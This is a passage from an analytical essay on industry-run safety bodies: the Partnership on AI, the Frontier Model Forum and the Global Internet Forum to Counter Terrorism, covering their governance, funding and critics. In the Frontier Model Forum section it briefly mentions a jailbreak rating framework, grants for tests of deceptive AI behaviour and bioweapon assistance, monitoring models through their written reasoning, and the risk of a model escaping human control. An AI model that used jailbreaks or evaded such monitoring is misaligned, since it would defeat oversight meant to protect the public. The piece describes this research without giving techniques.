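One of the harshest criticisms came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate student in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the partnership. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted talk of ethics to avoid legal limits on their products, and that the partnership's academic and nonprofit members made this effort look respectable.

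The main example came from California, where a 2018 bill replaced cash bail with a system that relied more on risk assessment tools. These tools use statistics to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. That November the partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the state's Judicial Council. The draft set minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, on subjects such as bias in the data, training for users and review after deployment.

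Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the tools altogether. The tools usually rely on data about arrests, convictions and imprisonments, which the four considered a poor guide to how a person will behave. They also thought a list of technical requirements would make the practice look acceptable. One of the colleagues wrote that "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." The group urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to take the lab out of the partnership. Ito complained privately that the partnership watered down the lab's advice, but the lab stayed, and the partnership still listed it as a member in 2025.

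The partnership's 2019 report on these tools only partly supports the criticism. After the objections, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on the basis of a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession", while VentureBeat says the partnership opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment. Both descriptions can fit a report that sets minimum requirements, because such requirements can rule out the tools now in use while leaving room for better ones. The objections changed the text, so the nonprofit members had some power.

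Ochigame also points out that none of the major companies in the partnership sold pretrial risk tools, so the funders lost no business by opposing them. This point is harder to answer. Facial recognition was a much larger market, and Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were all in it. If commercial interests limited what the partnership would say, we would expect it to be more cautious about facial recognition than about pretrial tools, as it was in 2020.

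### Baidu and Access Now leave

The search company Baidu joined in October 2018 as the partnership's first Chinese member (Partnership on AI, 2018) and left in June 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, summarising a Wired report, said Baidu had cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. Worsening relations between the US and China may have contributed, but Baidu said it still shared the partnership's vision and was discussing renewal. The 2025 partner list does not include it. There is no sign that Baidu objected to how the founders had set up the partnership.

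Access Now, an international digital rights group, objected to how the partnership worked and resigned in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had joined hoping to influence companies, but had not seen the partnership change their attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly.

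The letter also described a disagreement about standards. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on some technologies, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It contrasted this with approaches based on ethics, risk management or supervised product trials. Access Now wrote that the members' views differed so much that the partnership's publications were of little use in its own campaigns. It concluded that the partnership could never adopt its position, and it preferred to work with governments that were open to bans.

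Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing how an industry works takes a long time, and that the partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Her examples of progress included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a competition to detect deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). She also said that work on fairness had influenced some companies but declined to name them, which made the claim hard to check. On facial recognition, the partnership had published an educational guide without taking a position. She said it decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always the best organisation to take a stance.

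Amazon and Microsoft had both temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police that June. This was during the largest protests in the country's history, so public pressure is a more likely cause than anything the partnership had done. There is no evidence that either company asked the partnership to stay neutral. They probably would not have needed to, because the partnership looks for agreement among its members and was unlikely to call for a ban while two of its founders were selling the product.

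Other campaigners later left more quietly. VentureBeat named the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and EFF as members that had led or supported bans on facial recognition. Of these, only the ACLU appears on the partner lists for 2024 and 2025. Human Rights Watch has also left. The lists don't include reasons, and companies have left too. Only Intel and Sony remain of the eight that joined in May 2017. Still, three of the four groups known to have wanted a ban can no longer argue for one as members. The ACLU has had a director on the board for most of the partnership's history, which shows that an organisation can campaign for a ban elsewhere and remain a member.

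### What agreement can achieve

Forums like this one can be useful because companies may adopt practices they helped to write, without waiting for a law. The partnership's best evidence for this is its framework for responsibly developing, creating and sharing synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. Eighteen organisations have adopted the framework, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC.

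Those organisations had to publish case studies showing how they applied it. The partnership published 16 in 2024, including some on how to tell audiences that AI has altered what they are seeing, and used them to develop recommendations for policymakers. This requires more than signing a list of principles, although each organisation describes its own conduct. American government bodies, including the standards agency NIST and the Department of Labor, have also cited the partnership's work.

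A forum that called for bans might lose the companies it hoped to influence, leaving campaigners to talk to each other. But seeking agreement gives the companies an advantage, even if no director ever interferes with a project. If the members cannot agree about a product, it stays on sale, so a company that wants to keep selling it gets what it wants and a group that wants a ban gets nothing.

### From seven pillars to chatbots in a crisis

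Most of the partnership's current subjects grew out of the original ones, and it has added newer technologies. For example, it now publishes research on how to monitor AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and how to detect their failures.

| Subject | Early work | Work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | The effects of AI on jobs and the economy, one of the first pillars | A report on giving workers a part in AI transparency, and a project on AI's economic future |
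| Media | Research on deepfakes from 2018 | The last case studies under the synthetic media framework |
| Safety | Safety as one of the first pillars | Reports on monitoring AI agents and detecting their failures as they happen |
| People and AI | Collaboration between people and AI, with case studies in 2019 | Guidance on how chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis |

The agenda has also moved towards companies that use AI in their business. The partnership's 2024 tax return listed fairness, transparency and accountability together as one of five focus areas. By October 2026 the research menu on its website had no heading for them but had one for "Enterprise AI". Some of the older work continued under other names, including the 2025 guidelines on collecting demographic data without harming the people it describes.

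The partnership's work on labour probably offers its funders the least commercial benefit. In 2024 it published guidance for AI developers on treating data workers fairly. These workers label and check the material that AI systems learn from, often as employees of outside suppliers, and better conditions for them could raise the developers' costs. Still, the founders had accepted jobs and the economy as a subject from the start, and no founder is known to have opposed a topic and been overruled.

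In 2020 the partnership's work left out at least one subject close to its founders' interests. That October a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founding funders, were monopolies. Lyons told VentureBeat that the partnership had neither published research nor formed a steering committee on how AI helps technology companies concentrate power. It did have a project on sharing the economic gains from AI more widely, which covers some of the consequences of concentrated power but not whether the companies should be smaller.

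The partnership sometimes criticises products close to its funders' business. In November 2026, its website featured a report finding that the software used to build AI agents does not consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor those agents. Companies can fix this with better record-keeping, without withdrawing any products. The partnership is not known to have recommended banning or halting a product that its funders sell. The closest it has come is opposing pretrial risk tools, which its funders do not sell.

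Its newest programme, on psychological well-being, could change that. In March 2026 the partnership held a two-day workshop on AI and suicide prevention with AI companies, clinicians, researchers, civil society groups and people with personal experience of the problem. It opened the programme that autumn and announced eight new partners in the field. The Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection* promises guidance on how chatbots should and should not be designed, with a first version in late 2026 and a final one in 2027 after public comment.

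Several of the partnership's members sell chatbots, so unlike the pretrial report, this guidance will apply to their own products. They would give up little by showing users a crisis helpline, but they could lose users by switching off a popular feature for people at risk. Advice to switch off such a feature would therefore be much better evidence that the partnership can act against its funders' interests.

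## The Frontier Model Forum: a body its member companies still run

On 26 July 2023, Google and Microsoft, two founders of the Partnership on AI, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in announcing the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the Partnership, the forum gave outsiders no seats. It focused on the safety of "frontier" models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its stated aims were to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer (Anthropic, 2023).

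According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the forum, and Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads it. The forum does not claim to oversee its members. The founders said it would focus on "ensuring safe and responsible development", but the launch text gave it no power to inspect a company, delay a model or penalise anyone.

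### Members, money and votes

The forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and its members fund it through fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. By comparison, the Partnership on AI took in $9 million in 2024. If six members had shared the forum's 2025 total equally, each would have paid $500,000. The others could easily cover that amount if one member stopped paying, so the forum depends on the companies as a group more than on any one of them.

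To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of taking safety seriously, and intend to contribute. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for managing those risks. Applicants must also have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and commit to at least three years of funding. These requirements apply to applicants, and the published criteria include no procedure for checking a company after it joins or for expelling one that drops its safety reviews.

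Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its announcement that day, bringing the membership to six. The forum's list of news up to July 2026 records no other company joining or leaving. In November 2026 five of the six companies publicly praised a new forum publication. Meta did not, but that doesn't show that it had left. The forum does not cover the whole industry. Nvidia and xAI had no seat on its board at the end of 2025, though according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, both signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in September 2026.

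At that time the board had six directors, one from each member company. Four of them worked in policy or public affairs. Microsoft's director, Natasha Crampton, also sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, where directors from nonprofits also vote. Her fellow directors at the forum all work for companies in the same business as Microsoft. The forum's public account of its governance does not explain how the directors vote or how many must agree to change the rules.

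### What counts as frontier, and which risks count

The founders first defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excluded every model then in use, including their own. By 2024 the forum had a more workable definition: a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would qualify if it beat everything that had been in wide use since December 2025, even if it was well behind the current leader. The forum says it made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute.

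The definition still leaves out developers more than about a year behind, along with university researchers and firms that build products on other companies' models. Legislators use fixed thresholds instead. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European law sets its threshold at 10^25 calculations used in training, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A model stays above a fixed threshold even after competitors overtake it, but it eventually drops out of the forum's definition. This matters little as long as the forum uses its definition only to decide who may join. It would matter more if a regulator adopted the definition, because an ageing model can still be dangerous.

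The Frontier Model Forum has changed its description of its own purpose more than once. An earlier version of its *Our mission*, from 2024, helps date some of the changes.

| | Launch, July 2023 | 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Four, including uses of AI for climate and health | Three, without those uses | The same three, with "security" added to "safety" |
| Risks in scope | "A wide range of potential risks" | Risks to public safety and critical infrastructure | Significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats |
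| Research | Safety research that would enable independent evaluations | "Independent research and science" | "The science" of safety and security |
| Outside advice | An advisory board within months | A global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society | No mention of one |

There is a fair case for the narrower remit, since a small organisation can do a few subjects well, and a weapon built with one company's model would harm everyone. But the list leaves out discrimination, privacy, jobs, market power and chatbots' effects on their users, several of which the Partnership on AI has taken up. The 2024 membership criteria required companies to support independent studies of AI's effects on society, yet none of the forum's own briefs or reports up to July 2026 has a title on that subject. The omission is less clear for the risk of a model escaping human control, which the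 mission statement does not name. The forum's agreement on sharing information covers "model autonomy", and in January 2026 the forum published a brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

The founders' clearest unkept promise was to create an advisory board. The board would have had no vote, but its members could have complained in public if the forum ignored them. The forum's news list contains no announcement of appointments to the board, and nobody outside the companies had the standing to insist that the founders keep their promise.

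### What the forum has produced

The staff work on biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, and companies' frameworks for recognising and managing severe risks. Outside experts take part in some of this work. The biology group, for instance, met every two months with specialists from inside and outside the companies. But the member companies decide whom to consult and what to do with the advice.

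The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Four of the reports, published between April and August 2025, explain how to put a safety framework into practice, including how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks.

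The forum has since moved from describing practices to proposing a common measure. In November 2026 it released a system for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that yields only advice of little practical use would rate low, while one that gives any user a working attack would rate high. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the system to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. Anyone may comment until 21 December 2026, but the forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". The system will be of little use unless different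 assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which the forum also plans to test.

The AI Safety Fund is the forum's largest financial project. The four founders set it up in late 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and it came to $12 million. It has made two rounds of grants:

| Round | Recipients | Total | Main subjects |
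|---|---|---|---|
| First, which opened in April 2024 | 12 | $4 million | Tests of biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, synthetic content |

Less than $2.8 million can be left, before subtracting any running costs. The forum intends to spend it on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. Its news up to July 2026 includes no announcement of a third round.

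Some of the fund's grants paid for research that could embarrass the donors, which suggests that the fund did not exist only for publicity. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. A high score is a sign that the model could be dangerous. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could assist with bacterial weapons.

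The forum, which AI companies run, now manages the fund and gives out its money for research on the dangers of those companies' products. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. As far as anyone knows, the founders did not arrange this, but they could have looked for another outside manager.

The information-sharing agreement, which the members signed in March 2025, is probably the forum's most distinctive achievement. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share under it. These are weaknesses in their models, such as a jailbreak or corrupted training data, warnings about people trying to steal or tamper with a model, and worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The forum's mandate was to connect industry, civil society and government, but only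 its member firms signed the agreement. The forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on reporting and responding to incidents that May, and says it wants the arrangement to support wider collaboration over time.

### A lobby or a private channel

The forum drew suspicion from its first day, when Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it a trade organisation and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The forum states that it does not lobby, but it has sent five formal comments to American government bodies, joined the consortium of the government's AI Safety Institute as a founding member, and testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June 2026. American disclosure law generally does not treat answers to official requests or testimony to Congress as lobbying, so the forum can have a good deal of influence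 and still accurately state that it does not lobby.

The forum's influence on rules may come more from being first than from persuasion. In May 2025 it published a brief on when a model's biological abilities should trigger further checks or stronger safeguards, and described it as an emerging industry consensus. An official with few specialists on staff could easily start from that text when writing a rule on the subject. The companies would then have helped decide when their own duties begin. Critics have identified an opportunity for abuse, but to show that it has weakened a particular rule, they would need to compare drafts from before and after the forum's involvement.

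The choice of subjects can also favour members. In February 2026 the forum issued a brief on adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. Members lose money when competitors copy their work this way. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also treat the practice as a threat to the country and accuse six Chinese companies of it in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). When members' interests and public safety coincide, as they do here, the choice of subject reveals little about which the forum put first.

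The best defence of a company-only forum is that competitors need somewhere private to exchange dangerous information. Suppose one company discovers a phrase that makes its model explain how to attack a power grid, and suspects the phrase works on other models too. Publishing it would help attackers, while telling a rival informally would expose a weakness and might worry the company's lawyers. The warning is more likely to arrive in time if the companies have already agreed what they may share and how.

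This is a convincing argument for keeping the warnings private, but not for giving company employees every seat on the board, since independent directors could oversee the forum without seeing any jailbreaks. It also doesn't apply to thresholds and rating systems, which the forum already publishes. In a March 2025 brief, the forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those released to the public, those shared only with trusted experts, and those kept inside the company. Some results would help someone build a weapon, but a company may also want to withhold a result because it is embarrassing, and the companies drew up the tiers themselves.

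### Terms that need no theory of inheritance

The forum is a useful baseline for the other cases because the people who wrote its terms can still change them. If the six companies wanted it to study how chatbots affect teenagers, their directors could presumably add the subject at the next meeting. Campaigners who wanted the same thing would have no director to vote for it. The remit has stayed within what the companies want because they still control it, so habits formed in 2023 aren't needed to explain it.

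The changes since the launch fit the same explanation. The founders loosened the definition of a frontier model, dropped an aim and admitted two competitors. No outsider could have forced these changes, so none of them is a case of the body escaping its founders' control. The companies have also used that control to drop commitments, as they did with the advisory board, so a founder that keeps the votes may not keep all of its original terms.

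Amazon and Meta may have agreed with the terms when they joined, since they had to meet criteria that the founders had set. But with two seats out of six, they could not have outvoted the founders if they had disagreed. Inherited habits may also matter a little, for instance if staff with a biosecurity background keep proposing biosecurity projects. The founders are still in charge after three years, so that effect can't be measured separately.

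Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, have since sought stronger powers elsewhere. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a new standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, company reports after safety incidents and the accreditation of auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

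Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, that plan stalled partly because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Meta's opposition may also explain why the three companies did not try to strengthen the forum, where Meta has a seat. Creating a new organization alongside the forum would be layering, in Mahoney and Thelen's terms.

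The plan has revived and sharpened objections to the forum. The new body would decide which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry fear that its standards would keep out rivals, especially developers who release their models openly. According to 李, a person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution, and doubted that such organisations solve the underlying problem. Stan lists Nick Clegg, who championed the Oversight Board while at Meta, among the recent critics of letting AI companies police themselves.

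## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism: a company project made into a nonprofit

Google, Meta and Microsoft, three members of the Frontier Model Forum, had already built a shared safety body in another field. On 26 June 2017, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), according to GIFCT's *Who We Are*. The four companies ran it themselves as a joint project until 2020, when it became a separate nonprofit with its own staff. Its history therefore shows how much legal separation changes when the founders stay involved.

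### A shared list of fingerprints

Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that the companies acted under pressure from American and European governments after deadly attacks in Paris and Brussels. They also faced a practical problem, since a recruiter for Islamic State might approach someone on a large, open platform and then move the conversation to a smaller one with looser rules, so no company could follow the whole process. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025) describes company employees comparing notes in hallways and coffee breaks at meetings called by governments and international bodies. It is an insider history, since Naureen Chowdhury Fink is GIFCT's executive director and Erin Saltman is one of its senior directors.

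The companies' main joint product was a database of hashes. A hash is a string of characters that software computes from a file and that can be used to identify it. Two copies of the same picture produce the same hash, and GIFCT's members can also use hashes to find pictures that look alike. Rebuilding a picture from its hash is extremely difficult, so companies can exchange hashes without passing on propaganda or information about their users.

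Suppose a moderator at YouTube finds an Islamic State execution video. YouTube computes the video's hash, labels the hash and adds it to the database. If somebody later uploads the video to Dropbox, Dropbox's software can compute the file's hash, find the match and alert a human reviewer. Dropbox then decides what to do under its own rules, because a match does not automatically remove the video.

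The database held 40,000 hashes at the end of 2017 and about 2.4 million at the end of 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports that the later total represents about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts.

### Separation after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. Within two days GIFCT's members had put more than 800 visibly different versions into the database.

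That September New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, met the founding companies at the United Nations, where they announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation. Fink and Saltman give two reasons for the change. GIFCT needed to coordinate emergency responses across many platforms, and a separate body could assess companies that wanted to join better than their competitors could. Both reasons are sensible, but the setting suggests that the founders also had to show a response to two governments leading an international campaign against terrorist content.

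The new nonprofit hired Nicholas Rasmussen, a former American counterterrorism official, as its first executive director. The founders stopped running GIFCT from day to day and became its board.

| | Joint project, 2017–2019 | New nonprofit, 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | The four founders | The four founders | Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and two companies elected by the members |
| Who does the work | The founders' employees | An executive director and staff | An executive director and staff |
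| Formal outside advice | No standing committee | A committee of governments and civil society | A committee with a civil society majority |
| Who pays | The founders | The founders | The founders, plus compulsory dues from members |

The founders therefore kept their votes after GIFCT became a separate legal entity. In 2021 the founders' board approved the three-year strategy and the next year's budget, according to GIFCT's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board also controlled GIFCT's rules. In a letter in GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025), that year's chair, Courtney Gregoire of Microsoft, wrote that "the Board revised GIFCT's bylaws" to encourage broader participation.

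The revision allowed the members to elect up to two more companies to the board each year. Discord and Twitch won the first two seats, for 2026. They must win re-election to stay, while Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold their seats as founders. If the board decides by simple majority, those three can still outvote the two newcomers on anything, including further changes to the bylaws.

### A committee that advises

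The committee that GIFCT's founders set up guides the board and writes an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and performance, but has no vote. This is a smaller role than HSToday described in 2019, when it reported that an independent committee would "oversee the organisation's governance". The committee's chair can never be a government representative, and governments must hold a minority of the seats. The operating board reviews and updates the committee's composition, according to GIFCT's *Governance*, so the founders have a say in who advises them.

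The committee's membership differs from what the founders planned. HSToday listed the United States, Britain and Japan among the intended members. None of the three was on GIFCT's governance page in November 2026, which listed six governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. GIFCT does not explain the difference on that page. In the most recent change of chair, Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network succeeded Ghayda Hassan, who finished a three-year term in 2025.

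The founders' money gives them further influence. At the end of 2021 GIFCT began suggesting how much its other members should donate, based on their revenue, with the top tier for donations above $750,000. It received $3.2 million from members in 2024. Three founders paying the top tier's minimum would have supplied 70% of that, and four would have supplied nearly all of it. Dues became compulsory in 2025, when contributions rose to $3.8 million. This should make GIFCT less dependent on any one company, though its 2025 report still describes the board as providing its operating budget.

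GIFCT can manage on a small budget partly because its member companies find the material and compute most of the hashes themselves. In 2025 it spent only about $216,000 on incident response and the database together.

### Why the database began with a UN list

The founders needed to agree on what counted as terrorist content, but governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. The companies settled on the United Nations Security Council's existing sanctions list of people and groups connected with al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Images and videos that those groups had produced could go into the database.

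A serious advantage of this choice was that the companies could not easily stretch the list to cover speech they merely disliked, because it was narrow, public and written by others. But it left out nearly all far-right violence. After Christchurch, the founders made an exception for the attacker's video. GIFCT (2021) explained that any later exception required the operating board to declare an incident. Even then, the exception covered images and video but not documents. Members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the killer's manifesto, which the man who murdered 23 people in El Paso later that year cited as an inspiration.

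The most thorough criticism came from a study that GIFCT commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR kept editorial control and consulted about 40 people and organisations outside the member companies. Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, found that the counterterrorism field as a whole focused disproportionately on Islamist groups. They warned that a database built mainly around such groups could perpetuate this bias, though they did not blame GIFCT for creating it. Some of the people consulted said platforms had restricted political activists' posts because of a particular term or the name of an organisation.

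They recommended defining terrorist content by behaviour instead of by group, and the experts they consulted were in near agreement on this. A definition based on groups can stigmatise whole communities, and it works badly for far-right attackers, who often belong to no organisation. A definition based on behaviour would instead classify material by what it does, such as recruiting people or celebrating a massacre.

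### The wider categories and their critics

In July 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add three kinds of material to its database. Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database* lists them as attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist organisation's branding, and web addresses that the group Tech Against Terrorism had identified as leading to terrorist content. Culliford reported that GIFCT would also use lists from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and cover groups such as the Proud Boys and neo-Nazis.

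GIFCT's staff led the review, with proposals from outside experts and comments from member companies. The founders still held every board seat, so the change probably didn't go ahead against their wishes. They had good reason to want it, since the old rule had been useless against the video that embarrassed them most.

Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, objected that "the risks of mistaken takedown only increase" as the database expands. Critics of the UN list wanted the database to treat violent movements alike, while defenders of free expression wanted firm limits on what it could contain. These reasonable demands conflict. Replacing an outside list with broader criteria helps to meet the first, but it gives more discretion to the companies, whose judgement the defenders of free expression distrusted.

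Independent checks would ease this conflict. Allison-Hope and colleagues found near-consensus that a third party should review the database, and recommended that a person approve each hash before a company adds it. They also heard concerns that smaller companies would adopt the judgements of the few large ones that supply most of the hashes. People familiar with small platforms replied that those platforms often review matches by hand because they lack the technology to remove posts automatically.

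In 2024 researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database. They held sessions with platforms and with experts from six governments and civil society groups, and recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT's account of the review does not mention anyone inspecting a sample of the original images. Members can comment on each other's hashes, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback by the end of 2025. Most of that feedback was favourable, but it is little evidence that the rest of the hashes are accurate.

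### What the database contains now

GIFCT publishes the share of hashes under each label. At the end of 2025, about 92% of all hashes had a behavioural label and about 13% had a label for a particular attack, including some that had both.

| Type of label | Category | Share of hashes with that type of label |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Glorifying terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Behaviour | Graphic violence | 16.0% |
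| Behaviour | Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Behaviour | Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |
| Attack | Udaipur, India, 2022 | 39.5% |
| Attack | Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | 30.0% |
| Attack | Buffalo, United States, 2022 | 15.3% |
| Attack | Halle, Germany, 2019 | 10.6% |
| Attack | Nine other attacks | 4.6% |

These figures do not show whether the database still concentrates on Islamist groups. Islamic State and neo-Nazi films can both have the label for glorifying terrorism, so the 92% does not measure ideology. GIFCT does not publish the share of hashes that come from groups on the UN list, the figure critics would most need.

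The labels still give a rough minimum for far-right material. Far-right attackers carried out the killings in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, and the labels for those attacks cover about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the database. Under the original rule, that share would have been zero. The true share of far-right material may be much higher, depending on what the behavioural labels cover.

Even a full breakdown would be easy to misread. Christchurch accounts for more than 90,000 hashes and a 2023 shooting in Louisville for three, largely because people copied and altered the Christchurch video so many times. Only about 200 items are texts, four years after GIFCT announced that it would admit manifestos. The share is tiny because few attackers write a manifesto, but a single one can inspire several others.

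The operating board must still make a formal decision, with the executive director involved if needed, before members can add an attacker's own footage to the database under a new incident label. Discord and Twitch have taken part in these decisions since January 2026.

### The board that BSR recommended

In BSR's study, Allison-Hope and colleagues also concluded that a GIFCT board of only the four founders was "not a sustainable model". They recommended a review in two years and asked GIFCT to consider giving half the votes to companies and half to civil society groups and academics, much as the Partnership on AI does. They advised against giving governments votes.

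Some of those consulted thought civil society would lose its independence by joining the board and would do better on a stronger advisory committee. Others said GIFCT should remain a body "by industry, for industry". People also complained of "consultation theater", or consultation for show. To make advice harder to ignore, BSR proposed that the committee issue formal recommendations and the board answer them publicly, an arrangement borrowed from Meta's Oversight Board. GIFCT's board has since published a response to at least one of the committee's annual reports.

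When Discord and Twitch won their seats, GIFCT said that the larger board reflected BSR's recommendations. The expansion did follow a secondary suggestion, that the founders consider adding other companies, but the founders have not adopted BSR's main proposal, for equal votes. They chose to give other platforms seats while keeping every vote within the industry and a majority for themselves.

### X leaves

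The founders' share of the board also fell because one of them, Twitter, left. Elon Musk had bought the company and renamed it X, and it was no longer on the board when Twitch and Discord joined. In 2024 BusinessWorld, citing *The Sunday Times*, described turmoil within GIFCT over X's place on the board. The Community Security Trust, a British charity that monitors antisemitism, had found that propaganda videos from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were easiest to find on X, where its researchers located some in ten minutes. None of those groups is on the UN list, so the database's original rule would not have covered their videos.

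X ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said that X wanted "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts" and thanked it for its contributions. Nothing in that statement suggests that GIFCT expelled it. BSR had recommended a procedure for expelling companies that broke their commitments, but the board would have needed unusual resolve to use one against a founder that sat on it. By leaving, X also lost access to the database, which only members can use.

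GIFCT has otherwise grown. Seven companies, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, joined in 2025, bringing the total to 39. GIFCT activated its emergency response 14 times that year, twice as many as in 2024. Some of these activations were under a revised system that covers more kinds of incident. GIFCT was still responding to attacks in June and July 2026, in Montreal and the German town of Schongau, according to its *News & Updates*.

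### Outside pressure and the founders' consent

The standards changed the most of the six elements. GIFCT kept the UN list as one basis for labels and added attacks and behaviours, an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call layering. The agenda changed as new threats appeared, from Islamic State propaganda to live broadcasts by lone attackers and, in 2025, young people drawn into violence without a clear ideology. The remit remained terrorism and violent extremism online, although that phrase now covers much more than it did in 2017. Russell, whose committee can only advise, has warned against narrowing its scope again.

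Much of the pressure for change came from outside. Governments pushed for the original project and for its separation, the Christchurch attack made the old standard untenable, and BSR set out the critics' case in detail. The founders could probably have refused any of these changes, though refusing would have hurt their reputations somewhat and perhaps risked stricter laws. There is no sign that they voted against any of the changes and lost, so none counts as an escape.

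The changes to membership and funding came later and have been smaller. Dues and elections give smaller companies a stake in GIFCT. Those companies may eventually want more than two seats, but would probably need at least one founder's vote to get them.

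## Advisory boards at Google and Axon: dissolution and mass resignation

GIFCT became a separate legal entity, though its founders kept control of it. Google and Axon, an American maker of police equipment, created advisory boards that were never that independent of the companies. Each company chose the first members and could close its board at any time. Google closed its council nine days after announcing it. Axon's board lasted four years, until nine of its twelve members resigned together.

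### Google's nine-day council

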